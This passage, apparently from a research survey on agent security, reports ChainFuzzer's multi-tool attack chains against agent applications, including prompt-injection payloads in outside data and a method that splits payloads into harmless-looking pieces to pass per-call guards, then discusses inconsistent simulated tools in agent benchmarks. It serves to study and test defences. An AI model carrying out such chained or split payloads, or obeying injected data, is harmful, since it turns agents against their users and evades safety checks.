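Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source applications, including OpenClaw and AutoGPT, with 998 tools in total. The agents used GPT-5.1. ChainFuzzer found 2,388 possible chains, wrote reliable requests for 2,213 and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool, so testing tools one at a time would have missed most of the vulnerabilities.

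Only 140 of the 365 vulnerabilities involved a payload in outside data. The other 225 needed a malicious user, and keeping untrusted data away from the planner doesn't help when the user is the attacker. ChainFuzzer also wrote its requests to lead the agent through each chain step by step, so the results show that the chains are exploitable but not how often ordinary requests would trigger them. For risky commands, ChainFuzzer counted a success once the payload had influenced the command, whether or not any damage followed.

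On a sample of confirmed vulnerabilities, the original payload worked in 18.2% of attempts, and changing its form raised this to 88.6%. One method splits the payload into harmless-looking pieces that a later step puts back together. A guard that checks each call separately might let every piece through.

Chains that run through saved files are also difficult for information-flow control. If an agent copies a supplier's text into the company's ledger, the text has to keep its untrusted label in the file, or another agent may treat it as trusted a week later. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in a survey of 116 papers tested attacks that build up over several sessions, so there is little evidence on how well defences handle them.

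### Simulated tools that have to agree

When a task uses several tools, simulating them can produce inconsistent results. A real payment to the printer lowers the bank balance, adds a ledger entry and triggers a confirmation email. These changes are consistent because they all result from the same payment. If a separate language model simulates each tool, the simulated bank might confirm the €1,240 payment while the simulated ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid.

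Both outputs look fine separately. Leaving aside chance and other people's actions, let $s_0$ be a possible starting state of the whole environment, $a_{\le t}$ the calls up to step $t$, $O_t$ the output that the real tool would then return, and $\hat{o}_t$ the simulated output. Every output is plausible by itself if

$$\forall t\ \ \exists s_0:\quad O_t(s_0, a_{\le t}) = \hat{o}_t,$$

which allows a different starting state to explain each output. The outputs agree with each other only if one starting state explains them all:

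$$\exists s_0\ \ \forall t:\quad O_t(s_0, a_{\le t}) = \hat{o}_t.$$

A starting state could explain either the bank's confirmation or the unpaid invoice, but not both. A grader who looks at one output at a time can't detect this inconsistency.

In a test, such a contradiction could make a careful agent seem unreliable. If the agent checks the ledger after paying and finds no entry, it may reasonably pay again. The tester would then record a duplicate payment that the real tools might not have caused.

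A single simulator that has the full history of calls, as in ToolEmu, makes contradictions less likely. Separate simulators could instead share a record of the current state, but they would have to update it correctly after every call. The models in EnvSimBench often failed to do this even when their replies were right. One simulator's mistake would then carry over into the others' replies, because they would be based on the same faulty record.

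EnvSimBench measures only part of this problem because it gives the model the correct state before each call. Its scores show how often a single call would leave an error in the record, but not how often separately simulated tools would contradict each other over a whole task.

AgentDojo would be convenient for measuring that, because the real tools in each of its workplaces already share one state. Researchers could replace each tool with a separate simulator, run the benchmark's correct sequences of calls, and count the runs in which the outputs could not all come from a single state. They would also have to compare the outputs with those of the real tools, since simulators can all return the same wrong balance.
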